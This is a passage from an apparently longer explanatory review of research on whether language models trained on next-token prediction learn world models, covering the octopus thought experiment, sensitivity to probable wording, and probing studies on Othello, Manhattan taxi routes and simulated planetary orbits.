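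In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts with great accuracy how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

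The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

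Bender and Koller gave two shorter examples. In one, a model trained on Java programs, but never shown one running, is asked to predict a program's output. In the other, a model trained on English text and on photographs not paired with the text is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agreed that both tests are unfair and said that was the point, since the training data lacks what the tests require. They conceded that public Java code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, so a model that recognised them would have some information about what programs do. Ordinary writing contains similar pairs, such as a recipe followed by a complaint about how the dish turned out, so the concession may apply to a good deal of text.

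When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer such messages with sensible advice, but they have also had post-training and many have learned from images, so they are not a clean test of the argument.

Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, the octopus could have a world model. It might keep a record of which islander has the rope and where the bear last appeared, and use that record to predict messages, without knowing what rope or bears are. The octopus also fails to predict B's replies about the catapult and the bear, and its overall accuracy looks good because most of the messages were small talk.

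Bender and co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and a broader claim has since grown up around it. Its strong form is that surface regularities, such as which words tend to appear near which, fully explain what language models do. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with invented languages whose rules go against the familiar patterns of real ones. They described the rules to several models but gave no example sentences, so copying familiar patterns would often give wrong answers. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The effect was weaker in a Llama base model than in models with post-training. These results count against the strong claim, but they do not show whether the models connect words to anything outside language.

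### Sensitivity to probable wording

The octopus handles a new message by relying on old ones with similar wording. If language models do something like this, their success at a task should depend on how common the wording is, even when the wording is irrelevant to the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from how models learn, which is by predicting internet text, and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

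One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same procedure works for any shift and any message. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while other shifts are rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

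GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones, which the experimenters had made by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% accurate if it was not.

McCoy and colleagues explained the effect of the message with Bayes' rule:

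*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should be zero for every output except the correct one, so how common the output is should make no difference. But if the model's decoding is uncertain, several candidates remain possible, and how common each one is affects the answer. Suppose the letters alone make the right word 4 times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong word is 20 times as common in such sentences. The wrong word is then 5 times as likely overall.

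A person who made occasional slips while decoding by hand would also lean towards sensible sentences, so this effect alone does not show that a model lacks the general procedure. The difference in accuracy between shifts is better evidence of this, because someone who knows the procedure can use any shift. McCoy and colleagues argued that some cases are harder than others for language models, but explicitly did not call any of them impossible.

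Later systems have closed much of the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. A difference reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. The model also still did worse on ciphers when the message was improbable, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

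In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on ciphers with all 25 possible shifts. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words and o3-mini, a later reasoning model, decoded 98.4%. With an average that high, o3-mini could not have failed often on rare shifts. But all the words were probable, so the result does not show whether improbable answers remain harder.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model on an easy task. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make each answer obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must say whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some thought. Changing 13 to 15 makes the puzzle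 trivial, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Easier versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

When Malek and colleagues reworded the easy puzzles to resemble the originals less, every model they retested did better. The models could therefore do at least some of the reasoning they had failed to apply. The gap was much smaller in the newer models, and all three in the table have since been superseded. These results show that prediction training can leave a model dependent on familiar wording, but they do not establish a lasting limit.

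### How averaging hides rare knowledge

An average loss would barely register failures like these if they were rare. Suppose that one word in a thousand depends on deep knowledge of the writer, as "mongo" did in Yudkowsky's example, and that the knowledge saves 17.6 bits on that word. Treating each word as one token, the average loss falls by

17.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0176 bits per word

or about 0.018. With the average saving of 3.3 bits, which allows for wrong guesses, the loss would fall by only 0.003.

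A model could gain the same 0.018 bits without knowing anything about the writer. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability of every correct word by 1.2% of its value, which a model could achieve by, for instance, predicting punctuation and stock phrases a little better. By the formula fitted to the Chinchilla models, the 70-billion-parameter model would also lower its loss by this much if it trained on about a third more text. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they model writers, and a model could have a lower loss than another but model writers less well.

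The share is larger when measured against only the loss that a model can still remove. For that Chinchilla model, the formula gives a loss of about 0.36 bits per token above the entropy floor, and 0.018 bits is 5% of this. Other differences between models could still hide an effect this small.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely simple patterns match the predictions of more than 1,400 saved versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context.

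This is strong support for the sceptics, but the 98% measures variation in the models' own probabilities, not the share of the loss that simple patterns can remove. The remaining few percent might include the predictions that need a person model. Michaelov and colleagues also used words in single sentences, which give a model little chance to learn about the writer. They found that larger models moved further from the simplest word statistics during training, which suggests that these patterns describe small models best.

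A network can learn something that has only a small effect on its average loss. Each rare word still leads to an adjustment during training, and a large enough network may have room to retain what it learns from them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested this by mixing examples of an artificial task into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Dilution therefore makes average loss a poor way to detect person models, but it leaves open whether a model has them.

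### Histories with the same next token

Another sceptical argument is that a predictor can do well for long stretches without keeping track of facts that matter only later. Two novels might be identical except for one line on page 3, in which the narrator either pockets a key or leaves it on the table. The likely next words may be the same in both for the next hundred pages, until the narrator reaches a locked door. A predictor that had lost track of the key would do as well on those pages as one that remembered it.

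A perfect predictor cannot lose track of a detail that affects later text, such as a key mentioned on page 3 of a story that opens a door many pages later. If two histories give some continuation different probabilities, they must also give different probabilities to at least one token along the way, and a predictor that treated the histories as the same would be wrong at that token. Perfect next-token prediction in every context therefore requires a system to distinguish any two histories with different futures. However, the system need not store the difference all along. A language model that still has page 3 in its context could look up the key when the door appears.

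Good average prediction requires much less. For example, a source might produce symbols in groups of three, where the first two are fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The second symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a first flip of 0 can be followed only by 00 or 11, and a first flip of 1 only by 01 or 10. A perfect predictor that knows where the groups begin has a loss of 2 bits per group, or about 0.67 per symbol, compared with 3 bits per group, or 1 per symbol, for one that ignores the first flip.

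Forgetting the flip hurts prediction a lot here because the flip matters every three symbols. If the source produced 999 coin flips and then one symbol that depended on the first two, forgetting them would add only 0.001 bits per symbol. A particular early detail matters about this rarely in most ordinary writing. Researchers have since used taxi routes and planetary orbits to test whether accurate networks have learned the state behind their data.

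### Evidence that networks track hidden states

The main reply to the state argument is that networks often represent histories differently even when predicting the next token does not require it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on symbols from sources with hidden states. An observer who knows how such a source works but cannot see its state can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each state after every symbol. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*, and they contain all the information in the history that helps predict future symbols.

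One source had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle whose corners each represented certainty about one state. Across all possible histories, the points formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle and recovered the fractal, even though the network had been trained only on the symbols, without access to the hidden states.

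They also used a source like the groups of three above, in which different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The network's activations still distinguished these states, although the information was spread over several layers and not all of it was in the last one. The network had therefore kept information about the more distant future that it did not need for predicting the next symbol.

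This is good evidence that next-token training can produce more than a summary of the next token. But the linear map is only a probe, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The sources were also small, and their hidden states often affected the loss. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) studied how networks compute such beliefs. They found that single-layer transformers had learned a restricted form of Bayesian updating that approximates the ideal observer. Its departures from the exact calculation followed a pattern that theory could predict from the way transformers combine information from earlier positions.

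Large language models may also form a representation without being able to apply it well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on a task that depended on an underlying set of states. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fully solve it, though many leading reasoning models did much better than open-weight ones.

### Predicting with the answer supplied and generating alone

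In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that "next-token prediction" covers two different activities. During training, a network predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. When the trained model generates text, it has only the prompt and its own previous output to predict from.

A common objection to language models is that the chance of an error grows with the length of the text they generate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this the lesser problem, because the objection assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well, in which case another program might catch its errors and have it try again. They looked for a task on which teacher forcing would stop a network from learning to predict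 well in the first place.

Their task uses a map in which several separate paths lead from a central starting point. The network receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and must write the path to the goal. An easy method is to trace the path backwards from the goal, since only one path ends there, and then write it in reverse.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 such maps until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five when there are five paths.

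Teacher forcing had given the networks a shortcut. Given the true path up to some point, they could find the next point by following the link onwards, without knowing the goal. They learned to do this quickly, which left only the first step to train them on tracing the path backwards, and that single step gave too little guidance for them to learn the whole method. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step as a check, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

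A network that behaves this way can have an excellent prediction score. Suppose there are five paths and each point on a path is one token. The network guesses the first point and gets all the others right by lookup:

| Points on each path after the start | Top-1 accuracy with true tokens supplied | Loss per token | Whole path right when generating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.58 bits | 20% |
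| 10 | 92% | 0.23 bits | 20% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 0.05 bits | 20% |

The map and goal fully determine the path, so the entropy floor is zero and all of the loss is error. On long paths the error is tiny, even though the network has learned nothing about how to choose a path.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task. Hiding the true earlier points during training also worked on some of the easier maps. The networks could therefore represent a solution, but ordinary training did not lead them to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories. An author may settle a character's backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve. A network trained on the finished story can predict the resolution from the earlier pages without learning to plan it.

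The experiment used small networks and an artificial task. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that tasks that are otherwise too hard to learn can become learnable if the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning could in principle trace the path backwards before giving it forwards. Still, the result shows that a model can have a low loss when it is given the true preceding text, yet fail when it has to plan for itself.

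### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is mainly about the predictors that exist, not about a perfect one, and it comes down to four questions:

1. Do accurate predictors learn a map of their world? Sutskever's argument suggests that they do. Sceptics expect a collection of shortcuts that works in common situations and breaks down in unusual ones.
2. Do language models work out who is writing? They might infer a writer's traits, knowledge and aims and use them throughout a text, or they might respond only to topic and style.
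3. How well can models predict a particular person's words and choices, beyond what they would predict for anyone similar?
4. How closely does prediction loss track general ability? If deep knowledge affects only a few words in a thousand, models with nearly the same loss could have very different abilities.

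## Whether accurate predictors learn a map of their world

Nobody can list all the facts about the world that an ordinary web page depends on, so it is hard to check whether a language model represents them. Researchers have therefore trained networks on small worlds they can describe completely, such as a board game, a street map or a planet orbiting a star. The network receives only sequences of moves or positions and learns to predict the next one. The researchers then test whether it represents the board, the streets or the law of gravity.

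### Othello

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so anyone who has only a list of the squares played must replay the game to find out whose disc is where.

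Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square played. The network received no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top guess on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top guess was illegal 0.02% of the time.

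They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour, then let the network finish its prediction. Switching a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. For an altered board with ten legal moves, they counted the mistakes in the network's top ten predictions. The average was 0.12 mistakes per altered board, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, so memory of similar positions cannot explain the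 result.

The main weakness was that the nonlinear probe might itself have computed part of the board position from the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% with black, white and empty. A network may learn this encoding because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and the rule is the same for both colours.

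The simpler encoding also made interventions simpler. Adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations switched a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 mistakes in the resulting predictions. Adding another set erased a disc, with 0.02 mistakes.

The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty late in a game, and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board still changed late-game predictions correctly, with 0.11 mistakes on average. The network seems to have learned both a board and a shortcut, which neither side of the debate about world models would have predicted from accuracy alone.

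The result holds across several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needed no labelled boards. They also found that the models had learned similar features.

### How much of a probe's score the input explains

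An accuracy of 75% on Othello squares sounds like evidence of a partial map. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that such a number means little without two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a simple description of the input can already achieve, without the network. The *ceiling* is the best score that anything could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the useful measure is how much of it the probe recovers:

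share of headroom = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the simple description scores 0.80 and the maximum score is 1, a probe that scores 0.90 achieves half the possible improvement, and one that scores 0.80 does no better than the simple description.

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the list of moves determines the board. For the floor, Garg used a description that records which player placed the disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores captures, so discs never change colour.

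| How the probe sorts squares | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Player to move, opponent, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a description that ignores captures, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The probe for the relative encoding recovers nearly all the headroom above that description, which is strong evidence that the network does track them. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom, but Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. Their best probe was 98.3% accurate, which would correspond to about 90% of the headroom.

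The ceiling matters when researchers compare scores across different data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, which requires working out how much the studies differ beyond random error. When random error came to dominate the data, a probe's score for a quantity that depends on those differences fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data contained less information. The network recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score is not evidence that the network had become worse at the problem.

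Garg also applied the method to a language model trained on real text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that linear probes could recover the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2. Garg computed a floor using only fragments of two to four characters from each name. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a predictor accounts for. The last two columns are for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

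| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The spelling of a place's name is surprisingly informative about its location, but for places across the world and the United States, the probes close 63% to 77% of the gap between spelling-based prediction and perfect prediction. Within New York City they close almost none of it. Names there often include a borough or a number, and the probes may have relied on those.

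These shares are approximate. Garg set the ceiling at 1, which can only understate the shares, but a better method of predicting location from a name's spelling would raise the floor and lower them. The floor also leaves out other simple sources of geography, such as counts of which words appear together in the training text. And a probe alone cannot show that Llama-2 uses the coordinates when it predicts text. Still, this is good evidence that prediction training gave a real language model information about where places are, beyond what their names supply.

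### The Manhattan taxi

Transformers trained on routes through Manhattan looked like a clear case of high accuracy without a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used routes between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides. The true map had 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route listed the start, the destination and then compass directions such as "N" or "SW". One set of routes followed the shortest path, another followed the shortest path under simulated traffic, and a third moved at random.

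All the networks did extremely well on the usual measures. Their top guess for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. They produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argued that legal next turns are a weak test. They gave the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full. This is the problem, raised by sceptics, of histories that differ but allow the same next token. The remedy is to compare longer continuations, which they did in two ways:

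- The *compression* test takes two routes that arrive at the same intersection with the same destination. Any continuation that the network accepts after one route should also be acceptable after the other.
- The *distinction* test takes routes that lead to different situations. The network should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other, and these should match the true map.

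The networks trained on shortest paths and on simulated traffic scored 0.10 and 0.05 out of 1 on compression, while the network trained on random routes scored 0.50. The random-route network scored almost perfectly on distinction, where the other two did poorly.

They also tried to draw each network's map from 6,400 of its routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when it could not explain a route otherwise. Even the random-route network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in following a correct map.

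When the experimenters forced detours by replacing 10% of the shortest-path network's turns with random legal ones, it completed only 8% of its routes validly. The random-route network completed 74% validly even when they replaced three-quarters of its turns, but only 51% when the replacements were the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability.

The same tests gave very different results for two Othello networks trained by Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and completed at least 97% of its games legally when some of its moves were randomly replaced. The network trained on about 112,000 championship games scored 0.00 on compression and completed 5% of its games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced.

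### Inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-route network and reached a very different conclusion. To find a direction in the network's activations that represented each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. On new rides, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

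They tested whether the network used the directions by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one turn from the destination but on different sides of it. With the taxi at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

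The activations also encoded the streets. Given the activations and a legal turn, a probe identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of its training. In another test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's activation direction, supplied a turn and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

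Besides the map, two mechanisms identified in the network help it find a route. One tracks the taxi's position by reading it from several earlier points in the sequence, so the network does not recompute it from the full list of turns. The other is a *goal compass*, which encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination with a median error of 18 degrees. Forcing the compass to point elsewhere made the taxi travel in that direction. With the compass removed, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

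Although the network has a faithful map, the one Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes was strange. Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to overlap between the directions that represent intersections. The network represents about 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation between them fits into 244 of its 1,600 dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be independent, and a strong signal for one intersection partly activates others. This does little harm while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong, but as that signal weakens and noise builds up, a wrong intersection can become the most active. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

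Many of these mix-ups are harmless because the network has similar internal representations for intersections that allow the same turns. A turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is therefore usually legal at the actual one, and the earlier positions help the network recover.

All the tests that the network had failed pushed it into conditions where the signal weakens:

- **Map drawing.** The routes used to draw the map joined points a median of 32 turns apart, whereas training rides started about 9 turns from their destination. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of these rides, although its position was still readable 99% of the time.
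- **Detours.** Repeatedly forcing the least likely legal turn drove the taxi away from its destination and along very unusual routes. The network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides.
- **Compression.** In all 146 pairs of routes that they inspected, the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during long continuations. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the starting position remained readable in nearly every case.

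The interventions support this account. Clearing the noise in the position signal removed between 63% and 90% of the probability that the network gave to illegal turns, depending on the type of failure. Continually strengthening the correct position raised the share of long rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of detour rides completed from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These repairs were partial, so interference with the position signal probably doesn't fully explain the detour and compression results.

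The account can also explain the result of the control with random errors. Mistaking one intersection for another produces systematic errors, which could distort a reconstructed map more than random errors at the same rate.

Beckmann and colleagues' findings overturn the earlier verdict for the random-route network, but not for the other two:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered by probe | Long rides with no illegal turn |
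|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | about 100% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random | about 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

Both networks with poor maps still represented the rough direction of the destination. That, together with information about which turns are usually legal, was evidently enough for ordinary rides. The random routes were also the largest training set, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million and 1.7 billion for the other two, so the difference in map quality may come partly from the amount of data as well as its variety.

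### Training a network to predict its own next state

The training objective also affects the map. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to keep a compact summary of the current state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an objective that encourages one. During training, a small extra network receives the transformer's final activations at one token, together with the next token, and must predict the transformer's final activations at that next token. The transformer learns to produce activations that make this prediction possible. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a transformer met both this objective and ordinary next-token prediction perfectly, its activations at each token would be a belief state, meaning that they would contain everything in the history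 that helps predict the future.

They trained four transformers on the random taxi routes. One learned only to predict the next token, two learned by different methods to predict several tokens ahead, and the fourth used next-latent prediction.

| Training objective | Legal next turns | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
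| Several tokens (MTP) | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens (JTP) | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next latent state | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The legal-turn score does not distinguish the four models, but the maps drawn from their routes differed visibly. The map from the model trained with next-latent prediction had the fewest inconsistencies, and these were mostly confined to small areas. That model's activations varied along about 53 effective dimensions, compared with 160 for the model given ordinary training.

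A map drawn from a network's routes can mislead, as the taxi network showed, so evidence from inside the network matters. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks, both identified almost every intersection. A probe recovered 94.8% of streets from the network also trained on next-latent prediction and 81.9% from the one trained only on next tokens. The extra objective therefore seems to improve the representation of streets more than that of intersections.

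Next-latent prediction also solved nearly all the path-finding puzzles on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had done no better than guessing. On ordinary web text, however, it made prediction slightly worse. The perplexity of a model with 1.3 billion parameters was 10.5 with ordinary training and 10.8 with the added objective. A change that gives a network a better map in one setting can therefore slightly worsen its predictions in another.

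### Planets and the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity.

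They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. To find out what it had learned, they designed a test called an *inductive bias probe*. Despite the name, it reads nothing from the activations. It examines what the network learns from a small amount of new data, on the reasoning that a network with Newton's laws should use them to fill the gaps. In its simplest form, the test works like this:

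1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, for example by labelling each possible board 0 or 1 at random.
3. Train a copy of the network on a few examples of the task and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many invented tasks.
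5. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs across all the tasks.

The network *respects* states if it always gives the same answer for two games that reach the same board. It *distinguishes* states if it gives different answers, on enough of the tasks, for games that reach different boards. Both conditions are necessary because a network that answered 0 to everything would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any.

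A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to predict moves did not help. After training, four other kinds of network were better at respecting boards but worse at distinguishing them.

This can be consistent with the finding that Othello networks represent the board and use that representation, because the experiments test different uses of it. The interventions by Nanda and colleagues show that a network uses the representation to predict moves, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on it when learning something new.

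Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained one to output the board, its board often had some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real one. The taxi network grouped intersections in a similar way while keeping a faithful map, so this grouping alone is not evidence that a map is missing.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A planet's state can vary continuously, so the experimenters compared the network's answers with those of a simple program that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

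They then trained it to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its predictions. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

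which does not depend on distance at all. When the experimenters gave the true state to the comparison program, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison program was given the masses, whereas the network had only the orbits. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so no network could work out the full force from the orbit alone. But a network that used Newton's law should still have shown the right dependence on distance, and three of the five formulas did not include distance.

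### What the orbit network was missing

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three features of the set-up.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Tokens start with random representations, so those of neighbouring intervals are initially no more similar than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute accurate distances or a force that depends on them. Using fewer intervals, or feeding in coordinates as ordinary numbers, solved this problem.

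Using numbers also caused a problem, because small errors grew as the network built on its own predictions, and the predicted planets could fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With this change, networks that used numbers predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, at every amount of data tested.

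Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law. The remaining problem was how much history it could see. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun, so two positions are enough to predict the next. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and for the shape of its ellipse:

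| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network computed something close to Newton's force. Given a hundred, it used a method more like Kepler's, fitting an ellipse to the path so far and continuing along it. These are only probe results, and they need a baseline like Garg's because the force in these simulations depends only on the current position, which the network receives as input. The position alone may therefore account for some of the 0.9.

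The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. The more accurate network therefore used the less fundamental account of the planets. Kepler's ellipses are still a model of the world, and a good one for this task. But they would predict poorly if, for example, a second star passed nearby, because the path would no longer be an ellipse, while Newton's law would still apply.

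### Inferring a map from accuracy, or its absence from errors

High accuracy is evidence of a map only if a network without one would probably have scored lower. Testing whether predicted next turns are legal falls far short of this condition, because the taxi networks all scored about 100%, whether their activations reliably identified 13% of intersections or nearly all of them. Tests with long routes, forced detours and unreachable Othello boards are more informative because shortcuts that work in familiar situations tend to fail there.

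Training data matters for the same reason. Random games and random routes produced much better maps than expert games and shortest paths, probably because they included many situations where a shortcut would have made the network less accurate. Like expert games, human writing is purposeful and leaves out most of what is possible. But it is also vastly larger and more varied than 112,000 games of Othello, so we can't infer from either small world how good a map it should produce.

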